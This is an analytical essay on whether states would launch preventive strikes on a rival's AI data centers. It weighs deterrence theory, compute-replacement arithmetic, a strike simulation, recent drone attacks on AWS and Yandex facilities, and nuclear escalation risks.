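The cumulative risk of a wider war also grows with each round of strikes. Suppose the rival needs a year to rebuild, the attacker wants to hold it back for five years, and each round has a 10 percent chance of starting a general war. The chance that at least one of five rounds starts one is 41 percent. Leaders who considered only the first round would see a risk of 10 percent.

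### Attackers who risk few troops

Mearsheimer's theory is mainly about large armies. He acknowledges that a conflict between the United States and China would largely involve air and naval forces, and that this case needs more thought. A state that fires missiles at data centers does not lose soldiers every day the way a stalled invader does.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller expects attacks on AI to rely on methods such as missile strikes, cyberattacks and small teams of agents or special forces, none of which put large numbers of troops at risk. The defender could not threaten heavy battlefield losses, so it would have to threaten punishment against the attacker's own country. Destroying the attacker's AI facilities in return might not be enough, because a state that was losing the race might be happy to sacrifice its own program if its rival lost a better one.

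Deterrence by denial is also weaker when an attack would cost little. Mueller observes that if an attack costs almost nothing, the attacker has little reason not to try it, even when it will very probably fail. When C is close to zero, a tiny d is enough to satisfy the condition d × L > C.

Israel's air campaign in Syria supports his objection. In the decade after 2013, Israel bombed Iranian and Hezbollah targets there hundreds of times and lost one fighter jet to Syrian air defenses. This was a long campaign of attrition, but Israel lost so little that the length did not deter it. However, Syria could not hit back hard, whereas the United States and China could, and their AI industries are much bigger targets. Mueller himself thinks that crippling the American one by force would take more than a few small strikes.

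The obvious objection to Mueller is that a raid with few losses can still start a long, destructive war. Japan lost 29 aircraft and fewer than 100 men at Pearl Harbor, and then had to fight the United States for almost four years. Mueller accepts that small wars can grow into big ones, and Mearsheimer says that limited wars usually become unlimited. But Israel's raids on nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 did not lead to war. Iraq was already fighting Iran, and Syria was much weaker than Israel. The United States in 1941 had the industrial strength to fight for years, which makes Pearl Harbor the closer parallel to a strike on a great power's data centers, though a single case is weak evidence.

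The reply therefore only partly succeeds. An invading army meets resistance whether or not anyone has made a credible threat beforehand. After a raid, a long war would follow only if the victim's leaders chose it, despite the great harm to their own country and with the data centers already destroyed. An attacker could reasonably doubt that they would. So the prospect of a long war would deter a raid mainly as a threat of punishment, as Mueller argues, and only if the attacker believed the threat.

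The victim's threat to fight back is more believable when the attacker plans to strike repeatedly. Mueller points out that carrying out a threat is sometimes in the victim's interest. A government that expected another raid every year would have good reason to attack the bases and launchers involved, whatever it had said in advance. Repeated strikes are therefore considerably riskier than a single raid, even without counting the risk of nuclear retaliation.

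### Whether leaders see long wars coming

A long war can deter only leaders who think it might happen. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments usually go to war expecting to win, and often to win quickly. In his account, wars begin when two governments disagree about which of them is stronger, and end when fighting makes them agree. Fearon's example of two players who are both certain of winning has the same problem. Each expects the other to be the one that suffers from a long war, or expects no long war at all.

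We cannot tell from Blainey's cases how often leaders misjudge the length of a war. Historians of how wars began study governments that were willing to fight, and governments that foresaw a long war and stayed at peace are easier to overlook.

Some leaders have also foreseen a long war and wanted it anyway. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff in 1914, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war with France would be long and exhausting. He still favored fighting soon, because he believed that within a few years Russia would be too strong to defeat. Moltke's example suggests that a leader can favor preventive war even with a fairly realistic view of its costs.

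Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a more recent test. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, a report from the London defense institute RUSI that draws on data from the Ukrainian General Staff, says Russia planned to invade over ten days and then occupy the country so that it could annex it by that August. *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), from the Oxford research center CCW, concludes that Russia apparently intended to secure Kyiv in two days. By August 2026 the war had lasted longer than the First World War. CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* attributes Russia's failures to factors including poor planning, supply problems, low combat readiness, Ukrainian resistance and Western aid.

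Mearsheimer argues that Russia did not expect to conquer Ukraine quickly. He puts the invading force at no more than 190,000 troops, whereas Germany used 1.5 million to take the western half of Poland in 1939. Russia also proposed talks the day after it invaded, and withdrew from the Kyiv region around the time of the Istanbul negotiations at the end of March. He believes that President Vladimir Putin saw Ukraine's ties to NATO as a threat to Russia's existence and, with no blitzkrieg option, launched a limited attack, which then became a war of attrition.

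The evidence that Russia planned a quick victory seems stronger. A small army makes sense if Russia's leaders expected little resistance, and an early offer of talks makes sense if they expected Ukraine to give in. Russia also left the Kyiv region only after its advance on the city had stalled. Some doubt remains, because much of the material behind the ten-day plan is still secret, and RUSI presents its report as testimony rather than as an academic study. Both interpretations are compatible with Mearsheimer's theory, so the war does little to test it. But under either interpretation, Russia's leaders got a much longer war than they wanted, and the risk of a long war had not deterred them from invading.

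A raid on data centers might encourage the same kind of optimism. Military planners could estimate fairly well whether their missiles would hit the buildings. They would know much less about how the rival's leaders would respond over the following years, and a plan that ended with the buildings destroyed could look like a plan for a quick victory. In Mueller's view, the best conventional deterrent makes it impossible for even an enthusiastic and persuasive general to tell leaders a convincing story about an easy win. A state could make that story much harder to tell by showing that it would rebuild quickly and keep fighting. But this would do little to deter leaders who, like Moltke, already expected a long war and preferred it to falling behind.

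## How much delay a strike on data centers would buy

A strike on a rival's data centers would leave much of its AI program intact. The rival's engineers would keep their knowledge, and its trained models are files that it can copy and store elsewhere. It would lose chips, buildings and power equipment, but it can usually replace them. The strike would therefore delay the program, and the length of the delay would depend mostly on how quickly the rival could get new chips.

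### The arithmetic of replacement

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computing power added to the world's stock of AI chips each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. A related estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* has compute capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year. As a result, chips shipped in the last two years would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

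Let T be the number of months in which a country's compute doubles, and let its stock on the day of the strike be 1. Without a strike, the stock after t months would be 2^(t/T), so the chips delivered by then would come to 2^(t/T) − 1. If the strike destroys 90 percent of the stock and new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country has

0.1 + 2^(t/T) − 1 = 2^(t/T) − 0.9.

The rival's compute regains its old level when 2^(t/T) = 1.9, where T is the doubling time in months. This takes T × log2(1.9) months, or about 0.93T. If compute doubles every nine months, recovery takes a little over eight months.

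Destroying more than 90 percent of a country's chips adds very little further delay. A country that lost half its chips would need about five months to recover, and one that lost all of them would need nine, because deliveries over those nine months would equal its original stock.

The recovery is much slower if growth depends on the stock that survives. This could happen if companies buy new chips with the income from their old ones, or if investors will pay only for modest additions to whatever is left. The stock is then 0.1 × 2^(t/T), which returns to 1 after T × log2(10) months, or about 3.3T, which is 30 months.

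The two assumptions diverge further if the rival needs more compute than it had before the strike. The table gives the number of months until it has enough, with a doubling time of nine months:

| Compute needed, relative to the stock before the strike | No strike | 90 percent destroyed, deliveries on schedule | 90 percent destroyed, growth depends on what survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 8 | 30 |
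| 2× | 9 | 14 | 39 |
| 4× | 18 | 21 | 48 |
| 8× | 27 | 28 | 57 |

If chip deliveries stay on schedule, the delay shrinks from eight months to about one as the rival's goal gets more distant, so a single strike causes the longest delay when the rival already has all the chips it needs and is about to use them. If growth instead depends on the chips that survive, the delay is 30 months whatever the goal.

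The first assumption is probably closer to the truth for a rich country that can still buy chips, because chip plants would keep producing them after a data center was destroyed. But it is somewhat too favorable to the defender, because Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, and they still need buildings and power, some of which the strike would have destroyed. The nine-month doubling time is also a worldwide figure, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time were 18 months, every figure in the table would double.

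### A simulation of strikes on compute

A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute, published in 2026, replaces these simple assumptions with detailed forecasts. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the methods that run on it. If engineers learn to train an equally good model with half the computation, their effective compute doubles without any new chips. The simulation assumes that a country needs a certain level of effective compute to build a given kind of AI, such as superintelligence, and estimates how much an attack would delay the country in reaching that level.

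The author forecasts each country's chips by dividing an existing projection of worldwide growth between countries, using data on large computing clusters. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the author expects the United States to close off some of China's imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. The forecast of better training methods comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that forecast, compute speeds up the search for better methods because researchers can run more experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do research themselves.

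The lightest attacks in the simulation destroy either existing data centers or the plants that supply them with chips. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a rival's existing compute has very little effect on when it reaches superintelligence, because so many new chips are on the way. Attacking chip production gives a maximum delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early, because the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs by the time very powerful AI models appear.

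A medium strike hits both data centers and chip production. It doesn't cause a much longer maximum delay than attacking production alone, but it can come later and still be useful, because a country that has lost its old chips depends more on new ones. In the heaviest scenario, the attacker also destroys 90 percent of new compute every month. This causes the longest delays, since each loss sets the rival back more when it has less compute left.

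Even the heaviest attack does not stop a determined rival. An attack in the last year before superintelligence delays the rival by no more than three years in any scenario. For kinetic attacks in general, the author suggests a rough estimate of one to five years.

Better training methods could make up for much of the lost compute, because an attacker cannot destroy what engineers have already learned. Suppose a country loses 90 percent of its chips and never replaces them, but its methods become three times as efficient every year. It would regain its old effective compute in about two years. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed that improvement to 1.7-fold a year, recovery would take a little over four years. These rates are invented, but they show how a country could recover without rebuilding anything.

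The victim can also reallocate its surviving chips. In one version of the simulation, the government gives the leading AI company 90 percent of the compute that survives and of everything built later. The company stops serving customers and uses all of its compute for research. Together, these changes nearly cancel the effect of a medium strike.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, and its leading company has 20 and uses 13 of them for research. A strike destroys 90 units, and the government gives the company nine of the remaining ten, all for research. The country has lost nine-tenths of its compute, but the company has lost less than a third of its research compute. If the strike had destroyed only half of the country's compute, the same share would have given the company 45 units for research, more than three times as many as before. The simulation comes with a warning that a weak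 attack on chip supply could speed up the leading company in this way, by frightening the government into taking control. Other users would lose most of their AI services, but a government whose territory had just been bombed might well accept that.

Attacking chip production early achieves the most, but leaders then have the least evidence that their rival is close to anything dangerous. In Bas and Coe's models, a state often waits until a rival's program looks more threatening. A state that waited here would have to destroy a large stock of installed chips and then keep destroying their replacements. The author expects even a conservative plan to involve several dozen targets, so this would be the kind of drawn-out campaign that Mearsheimer thinks states try to avoid.

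### How far to trust the simulation

The results apply to a country that keeps building at full speed while under attack. The author accepts that investors and insurers would be reluctant to back more data centers after some were bombed, but assumes that the government would spend whatever it took to stay on schedule. The US government could probably afford the 2 percent of GDP that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for this year's spending, but it might need months to organize the money, a delay the simulation leaves out.

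The forecast of training methods may be even less reliable, because nobody has observed a full intelligence explosion and it is hard to know how much researchers could achieve with few chips. If finding better methods depends heavily on large experiments, a strike would greatly slow the search and cause longer delays than the simulation suggests. The delays would be shorter if AI systems can find better methods with little compute.

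The simulation also assumes that the attacker destroys a given percentage of a country's compute, without estimating the chance of destroying that much. In this respect, the resulting delays are upper limits. However, the simulation covers only attacks on compute, and an attacker willing to destroy other things might gain more time but also widen the war.

A strike could also delay the rival's program without changing who wins, and d in the condition d × L > C depends on whether it changes who wins. An eight-month delay could be decisive for a state that is six months behind, but it would do little for one that is three years behind, unless that state struck repeatedly.

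The strike could also increase L by making the rival more hostile. The simulation's author expects the victim to see the attacker as an immediate threat, move its AI program into protected facilities under military or intelligence supervision, and prioritize capabilities that could defeat the attacker. The victim would then have less reason to treat the attacker generously if it won. Suppose a strike cuts the attacker's chance of losing from 80 to 60 percent but makes losing 50 percent worse. The expected loss rises from 0.8 × L to 0.9 × L, so the attacker is worse off even if the strike itself costs nothing.

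### The gap between American and Chinese compute

The same percentage of damage would affect the United States and China very differently. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Suppose these shares roughly match each country's current compute, and China destroys 90 percent of American compute without losing any of its own. The United States would fall from 72 units to 7.2, leaving China ahead with 10. If chips kept arriving in both countries on schedule, the United States would regain the lead in less than three weeks. If the attack also cut American deliveries by 80 percent, this would take about six months. China would stay ahead only if American deliveries fell by more than about 86 percent. Destroying the existing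 chips would therefore be nearly useless unless China also stopped the United States from replacing them.

China would badly damage its own AI program by attacking the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. By its median estimate, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI compute. Those chips come from the same foreign plants that supply the United States. The simulation study describes a Chinese strike as almost infeasible because China would damage its own chip supply, have more targets to destroy, and be less able to project force overseas.

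An American strike would probably cause a longer delay than a Chinese one, since China would find it harder to replace what it lost. Epoch AI expects Huawei, which designs China's Ascend AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as China will make in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. China is therefore closer than the United States to the last column of the table. But the United States already has about seven times as much compute as China, so it needs the delay less.

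American planners would also be unsure how much compute they had to destroy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has bought, smuggled, made or rented remotely, and gets about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk piece starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do and gets almost the same number. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, so their agreement lends the figure some support. However, the second estimate assumes that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given time. The analyst considers anything from 10 to 30 percent possible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

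Because of this uncertainty, an attack could go exactly as planned and still leave more than half of China's compute intact. This would happen if American planners believed the total was 2.8 million and destroyed 90 percent of that, but the true figure was 5.6 million. An attack on China itself would also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### What happened when drones hit data centers

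The attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf and Yandex's in Russia offer some evidence of how quickly operators recover, though it is imperfect because both were wartime attacks with aims other than slowing a rival's AI development. According to Faye Simanjuntak's analysis for the Asia Society, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 US companies in the Gulf at the end of March for their suspected support of American intelligence.

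Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at first expected to recover quickly after Iranian drones hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates in early March 2026 and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and some of the firefighting caused water damage. *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (The National, March 3, 2026) reported AWS's estimate that it would need at least a day to fully restore power and connectivity.

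AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate clusters of data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline. In September, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and gave no date for restoring service there. For Bahrain, it promised another update in early 2027.

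Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. AWS began advising its customers in Bahrain to move after the first zone was hit, and most had moved before the second one failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). They could move because AWS had room for them in other countries. A company that lost the cluster it was using to train a leading model would have far fewer places to go, since few sites have enough chips close together. A large strike might also destroy several of those sites at once. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand because it affected more than one zone.

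The attacks may also have slowed new construction in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors nervous about the region's AI projects, but later developments cast some doubt on whether it failed. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, more than a year after the announcement. Emirati officials have suggested putting data centers underground, which would make them more expensive. In October, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that data centers in the region were becoming more expensive to insure and that Iran had threatened to attack them again if fighting resumed.

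These problems need not slow AI development worldwide, because companies can send their chips elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded in April that even a long war with Iran would probably have little effect on global compute growth, unless it escalated dramatically. Companies would find it harder to work around an attack on the United States or China, which together have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute.

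Yandex recovered most of its data within weeks of drone strikes on its data centers. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones damaged three of the centers in four days in October and that two of them shut down completely. *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, counted more than 80 cloud services with problems, including the one that gives developers access to Yandex's language model. By November, Yandex had restored access to all but 2.84 percent of customer data, which it could not recover, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The company also opened a new zone at an undisclosed location, with a limited range of services, and began backing up customers' virtual machines by default.

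Yandex's AI hardware may be a more lasting loss. All three of its supercomputers were in the data centers that Ukraine hit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and they run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. In the days after the first strike, it was unclear whether the machines had survived. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* described their survival as unlikely because the fire was so large, and predicted that Yandex would have to train future models on Chinese infrastructure if it had lost them. A strike could set a country back by years if it has no steady supply of new chips. But the attacks made little difference to the global AI race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

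## What retaliation would cost the attacker

A strike is worthwhile only if the attacker expects to gain more from the delay than it loses. Suppose a government values the delay at 2 units (d × L in the condition for striking) and would lose 200 units in a nuclear war. If the strike carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, the expected cost of that risk is 0.01 × 200, or 2 units. This cancels the whole gain, even before counting milder forms of retaliation.

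### The parts of the expected cost

The victim of a large missile attack on data centers could retaliate by destroying some of the attacker's compute, launching cyberattacks on its infrastructure, cutting off trade, or going to war, which could become nuclear. Nobody has reliable estimates of how likely or how costly these responses are, so the numbers in this table are invented. Each cost is the amount that response would add to the cost of the others.

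| Response | Probability | Cost to the attacker | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the attacker's compute | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Economic rupture | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Conventional war | 10% | 5 | 0.50 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 200 | 2.00 |
| Total | | | 3.45 |

The expected losses from the four non-nuclear responses total 1.45 units, less than the gain of 2, so whether the strike is worthwhile depends on the risk of nuclear war. It is worthwhile if that risk is below 0.275 percent, or about 1 in 360. If the risk is 1 percent, the strike is worthwhile only if the attacker values the delay at more than 3.45 units or thinks a nuclear war would do it less than 55 units of harm. At that risk, ruling out any one of the four non-nuclear responses would not make the strike worthwhile.

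That last result treats the risks as separate, but they are probably linked, because a nuclear war between the United States and China would most likely grow out of a conventional one. Suppose the 1 percent chance of nuclear war comes from a 10 percent chance of conventional war and a one-in-ten chance that such a war turns nuclear. The attacker's average loss from a conventional war is then 25 units instead of 5, and the strike is worthwhile if the chance of conventional war is below about 4 percent. The attacker's guess about whether the victim would fight at all therefore matters far more than it appears to from the table.

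The defender can also reduce what the attacker gains from a strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring attacks by making the American AI industry more resilient. If resilience halved the value of the delay to 1 unit, the non-nuclear costs alone would exceed it, and the defender would not need a credible nuclear threat.

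Retaliation by cyberattack may be growing more damaging. States have almost always used cyberattacks for limited, tactical purposes, according to Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*. Attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, struggled with complex classification rules and had too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale. Of these three constraints, Sulmeyer expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts the most. If so, a state that bombed the data centers of a rival with better AI might face unusually damaging cyberattacks in return, since the rival would probably still have copies of its models and enough chips to run some of them.

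An economic rupture is perhaps the response that depends least on the victim's resolve, because shippers, insurers and investors would have their own reasons to avoid two great powers that had begun bombing each other. The rupture would hurt both countries, and if the attacker relied on foreign chips, it might also set back the attacker's own AI program.

### A swap that could suit the weaker side

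Bombing the attacker's data centers in return may not deter a state that is behind in AI, because it may have less to lose than its rival. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that such a state might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen, a chess piece worth nearly twice as much. He refers to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary he wrote with two colleagues at the research organization RAND.

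Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance of winning the AI race against a single rival, and that wrecking both programs would give each side an even chance. If the state attacks and the rival retaliates in kind, the attacker's chance of winning rises from 20 to 50 percent. If it expected to come second in a winner-take-all race, the compute it lost was also worth less to it than the size of the investment suggests. The same exchange would hurt the leading state, whose chance would fall from 80 to 50 percent. The threat of retaliation in kind should therefore deter the leader much more than the trailing state, which has more reason to attack.

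The analogy is imperfect because destroyed compute, unlike a captured chess piece, can be replaced. If the United States and China each destroyed 90 percent of the other's compute, the United States would still have about seven times as much as China and could replace its losses faster. Both countries would gain time. The swap makes most sense for a trailing state that believes its rival is within months of a decisive breakthrough and that it can use the extra time better than its rival can, for instance to protect its nuclear forces. It makes much less sense for a state that only wants to catch up.

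The defender would therefore have to threaten more than the attacker's AI industry, because a matching response, though easy to believe, may not hurt a trailing state enough to deter it. A much harsher response would hurt enough, but the attacker may doubt that the defender would dare to escalate.

### Fearon's case that nuclear vulnerability will last

The harshest response is possible only while the victim can still destroy the attacker's cities. Fearon's argument in the same volume that AGI will not take this ability away has five premises:

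1. A nuclear power is safe from conquest because it can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's armed forces.
2. To escape this threat, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defense.
3. AGI will not make a disarming strike reliable.
4. AGI will not provide a nearly perfect defense.
5. A state that sees its deterrent weakening will find ways to restore it.

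He concludes that a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear power, or coerce it over its most vital interests. A state that reached AGI first would therefore not gain the sudden military advantage that might justify a preventive attack by its rival.

The first premise has the most evidence. In the age of conventional weapons, North Korea would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Its economy is tiny, and it has probably assembled only about 60 nuclear warheads, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), an annual survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Yet the United States has not invaded it and, as Fearon points out, has had no noticeable success in coercing it to stop developing nuclear weapons.

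Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 the United States had 3,700 warheads available to its armed forces and China had about 620. On Fearon's reasoning, the United States could not attack China safely despite having six times as many warheads. Even an attack that destroyed 95 percent of China's warheads would leave about 30. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other nuclear power. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will still have only about a quarter as many as the United States has today.

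The two forces differ even more in readiness than in size. The United States has about 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces. China may have around 34, though this number is very uncertain, and keeps nearly all its other warheads in storage. A surprise attack in peacetime might therefore threaten China's deterrent more than the figure of 620 suggests, and Chinese leaders have more reason than American ones to worry about the third premise.

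Fearon bases that premise on things that no intelligence could do. AGI cannot predict a submarine's route if the commander chooses it by tossing coins in private. Nor can it reliably forecast an event that depends on thousands of uncertain steps and has never happened before. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Cyberattacks on command systems might help the attacker, but their effects would probably be temporary.

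Similar reasoning applies to the fourth premise. An opponent can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs in. Fearon observes that smugglers already bring large volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

The second premise seems weaker, because it treats attack and defense as alternatives, when an imperfect first strike and an imperfect defense could work together. If a strike destroyed 95 percent of 620 warheads and a missile defense stopped 90 percent of the remainder, about three would get through. Losing three cities would be a catastrophe, and Fearon doubts that many leaders would ever consider a first strike worth the risk. But it is harder to be sure what leaders would tolerate than how submarines would behave.

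The fifth premise depends on speed. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a state with a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible in two to five years, because it would improve its weapons faster than its rival could adapt. The post assesses only technical feasibility and assumes that AI would greatly reduce the cost of military hardware. Fearon would reply that even brilliant designs have to be funded and manufactured, and that troops have to be trained to use them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure who is right. They note that nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not themselves connected to any network, but they don't rule out attacks on the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon's case looks strong if the rival leads by months, but weaker if it leads by many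 years.

If he is right, both sides of the calculation favor restraint. A country keeps its nuclear weapons whether its data centers are struck or it loses the AI race, so C stays high and L is smaller than people who fear permanent subjugation suppose. L would still be substantial, however. Goldstein and Salib think that a United States that lost the race could defend its own territory but could no longer police the world, and that the winner might fight many more proxy wars because its rivals could not credibly threaten nuclear war over them.

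### When fear for the deterrent becomes a reason to strike

A government that disagreed with Fearon could use the risk of nuclear war as an argument for attacking. The 1 percent risk in the example counts only what might happen after a strike, but waiting is also risky. Suppose leaders believe there is a 5 percent chance that their rival's AI will leave them without a working deterrent, which they consider as bad as a nuclear war, at 200 units. A strike that cut this chance to 4 percent would be worth an extra 2 units, raising the total gain to 4, which exceeds the expected cost of 3.45.

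Nuclear weapons protect an attacker as well as a defender, because they deter the victim from retaliating too harshly. Leaders who expected to lose that protection in three years would also have a reason to act early, since an attack on data centers would be safer now than later. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state in this position might feel an "imperative to strike first".

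Fearon accepts part of this. He considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike. In such a crisis, an attack on data centers might look like the start of a larger attack, and the chance that it would lead to nuclear war could be far above 1 percent.

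A state that fears for its deterrent, however, usually has other options besides bombing the rival's compute. It can build more launchers, hide them better or keep more submarines at sea. China has been doing some of this. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and it is building an early-warning system that might let it fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them. These measures cost far less than a war, and they work even if the rival reaches AGI.

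Some of the alternatives would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war, even when nobody had attacked. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or build a "dead hand" system that launches them automatically.

The danger of a preventive strike therefore seems greatest when leaders believe they have run out of time for safer measures. For instance, an intelligence explosion in the rival's data centers might convince them that new submarines would arrive too late.

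### Would a state risk nuclear war over data centers?

The victim of a strike would have strong reasons not to respond with nuclear weapons, since doing so would not bring back its chips and would invite nuclear retaliation. On paper, China could not respond that way to an attack with conventional missiles, because in November 2025 it reaffirmed its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has made no such promise, but Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear threats are believable only over the highest stakes. An American nuclear threat would be believable against an invader of American territory, but not against Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. A strike on data centers falls somewhere in between, because it would hit the homeland without threatening the state's survival.

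An attacker could therefore reasonably expect no deliberate nuclear response, but it would still have to consider two other routes to nuclear war. In the first, the victim retaliates with conventional weapons, the fighting spreads, and the losing side uses nuclear weapons or threatens to. Fearon compares such a crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A state with 2 units at stake and 200 to lose should drop out when the risk reaches 1 percent, while one with 4 units at stake should go up to 2 percent. The outcome depends on which side cares more and, as in a war of attrition, each may assume that it does.

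In the second route, the victim mistakes the attack for a nuclear one. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Both countries have bombers or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so a government under attack might not know which was coming. Mueller sees strong historical evidence that wars do not begin by accident, but that evidence includes no case of one nuclear power firing a large number of missiles at the homeland of another that was ready to launch on warning.

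The two closest recent cases ended without nuclear war. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Later that year Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. These cases suggest that such attacks do not usually lead to nuclear war, but they can't show that the risk is small enough. Even if each attack carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, there would be an 81 percent chance of two attacks passing without one. It would take about 300 attacks without a nuclear war to be 95 percent sure that the risk was below 1 percent. In the worked example, the decision depends on whether the risk is above or below roughly a quarter of 1 percent, which no historical record could establish.

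Mueller argues that this uncertainty helps the defender because even a small chance of a nuclear response makes leaders take the threat seriously. The attacker in the example is deterred even though it is 99 percent sure that no nuclear war will follow.

Threats of lesser punishment are less frightening, so the attacker has to find them more believable. Mueller describes several ways to achieve this, all with drawbacks:

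- Leaders can commit themselves publicly, so that backing down would be politically expensive. But American and Russian leaders have both failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.
- They can announce exactly which attacks will bring retaliation. An opponent then knows how far it can safely go, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away.
- They can put data centers near civilian populations, so that an attack would look more likely to escalate. This deters by exposing their own citizens to greater danger.
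- They can automate the response, which removes any doubt about their resolve and also any chance to correct a mistake.

The attacker's own nuclear weapons weaken all these threats, since even a victim that retaliates with conventional weapons risks escalation. If the attacker believed fear of escalation would cut the chance of a conventional war from 10 to 4 percent, the strike in the example would become worthwhile, though only barely.

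### Small attacks and the problem of proof

Large attacks with missiles or aircraft are the easiest to deter. Mueller thinks it safe to presume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because US sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could carry one out. An attack large enough to cripple the industry would also almost certainly provoke a serious response.

Sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations are easier to hide, and they may also do too little damage to justify a war. Mueller is certain that some attacks are small enough to carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody knows in advance where that threshold lies, and he suggests that even the victim's own leaders may not know.

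Suppose that a covert operation gains the attacker 0.3 units, and that the attacker would lose 0.8 to retaliation if the victim identified it. The operation is worthwhile only if the chance of identification is below 37.5 percent. At 25 percent, for example, the expected loss is 0.2. The victim could deter the operation by improving its investigations until the chance was 50 percent. Threatening to double the punishment would raise the expected loss by the same amount if the attacker believed the threat, but it might doubt that a government would do so much harm over such a small injury. Better attribution has few drawbacks, and Mueller calls it unequivocally desirable.

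Covert attacks also tend to achieve less. The attacker in this example would need about seven successful operations to gain as much as it would from the missile strike. If each operation had an independent 25 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the victim would have an 87 percent chance of identifying it at least once. A state that wants a long delay may therefore have to choose between one attack that everyone can trace and a series of covert ones that it probably cannot keep secret. The same problem applies to the milder forms of sabotage included in MAIM.

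Poor attribution can also lead the victim to punish an innocent country. A training run can fail because of faulty hardware or an engineer's mistake, and a government that already expected sabotage might blame its rival. Retaliation would then look to the rival like an unprovoked attack. Mueller advises states not to start secret operations against a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and escalation.

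## Nuclear programs that rivals considered attacking and left alone

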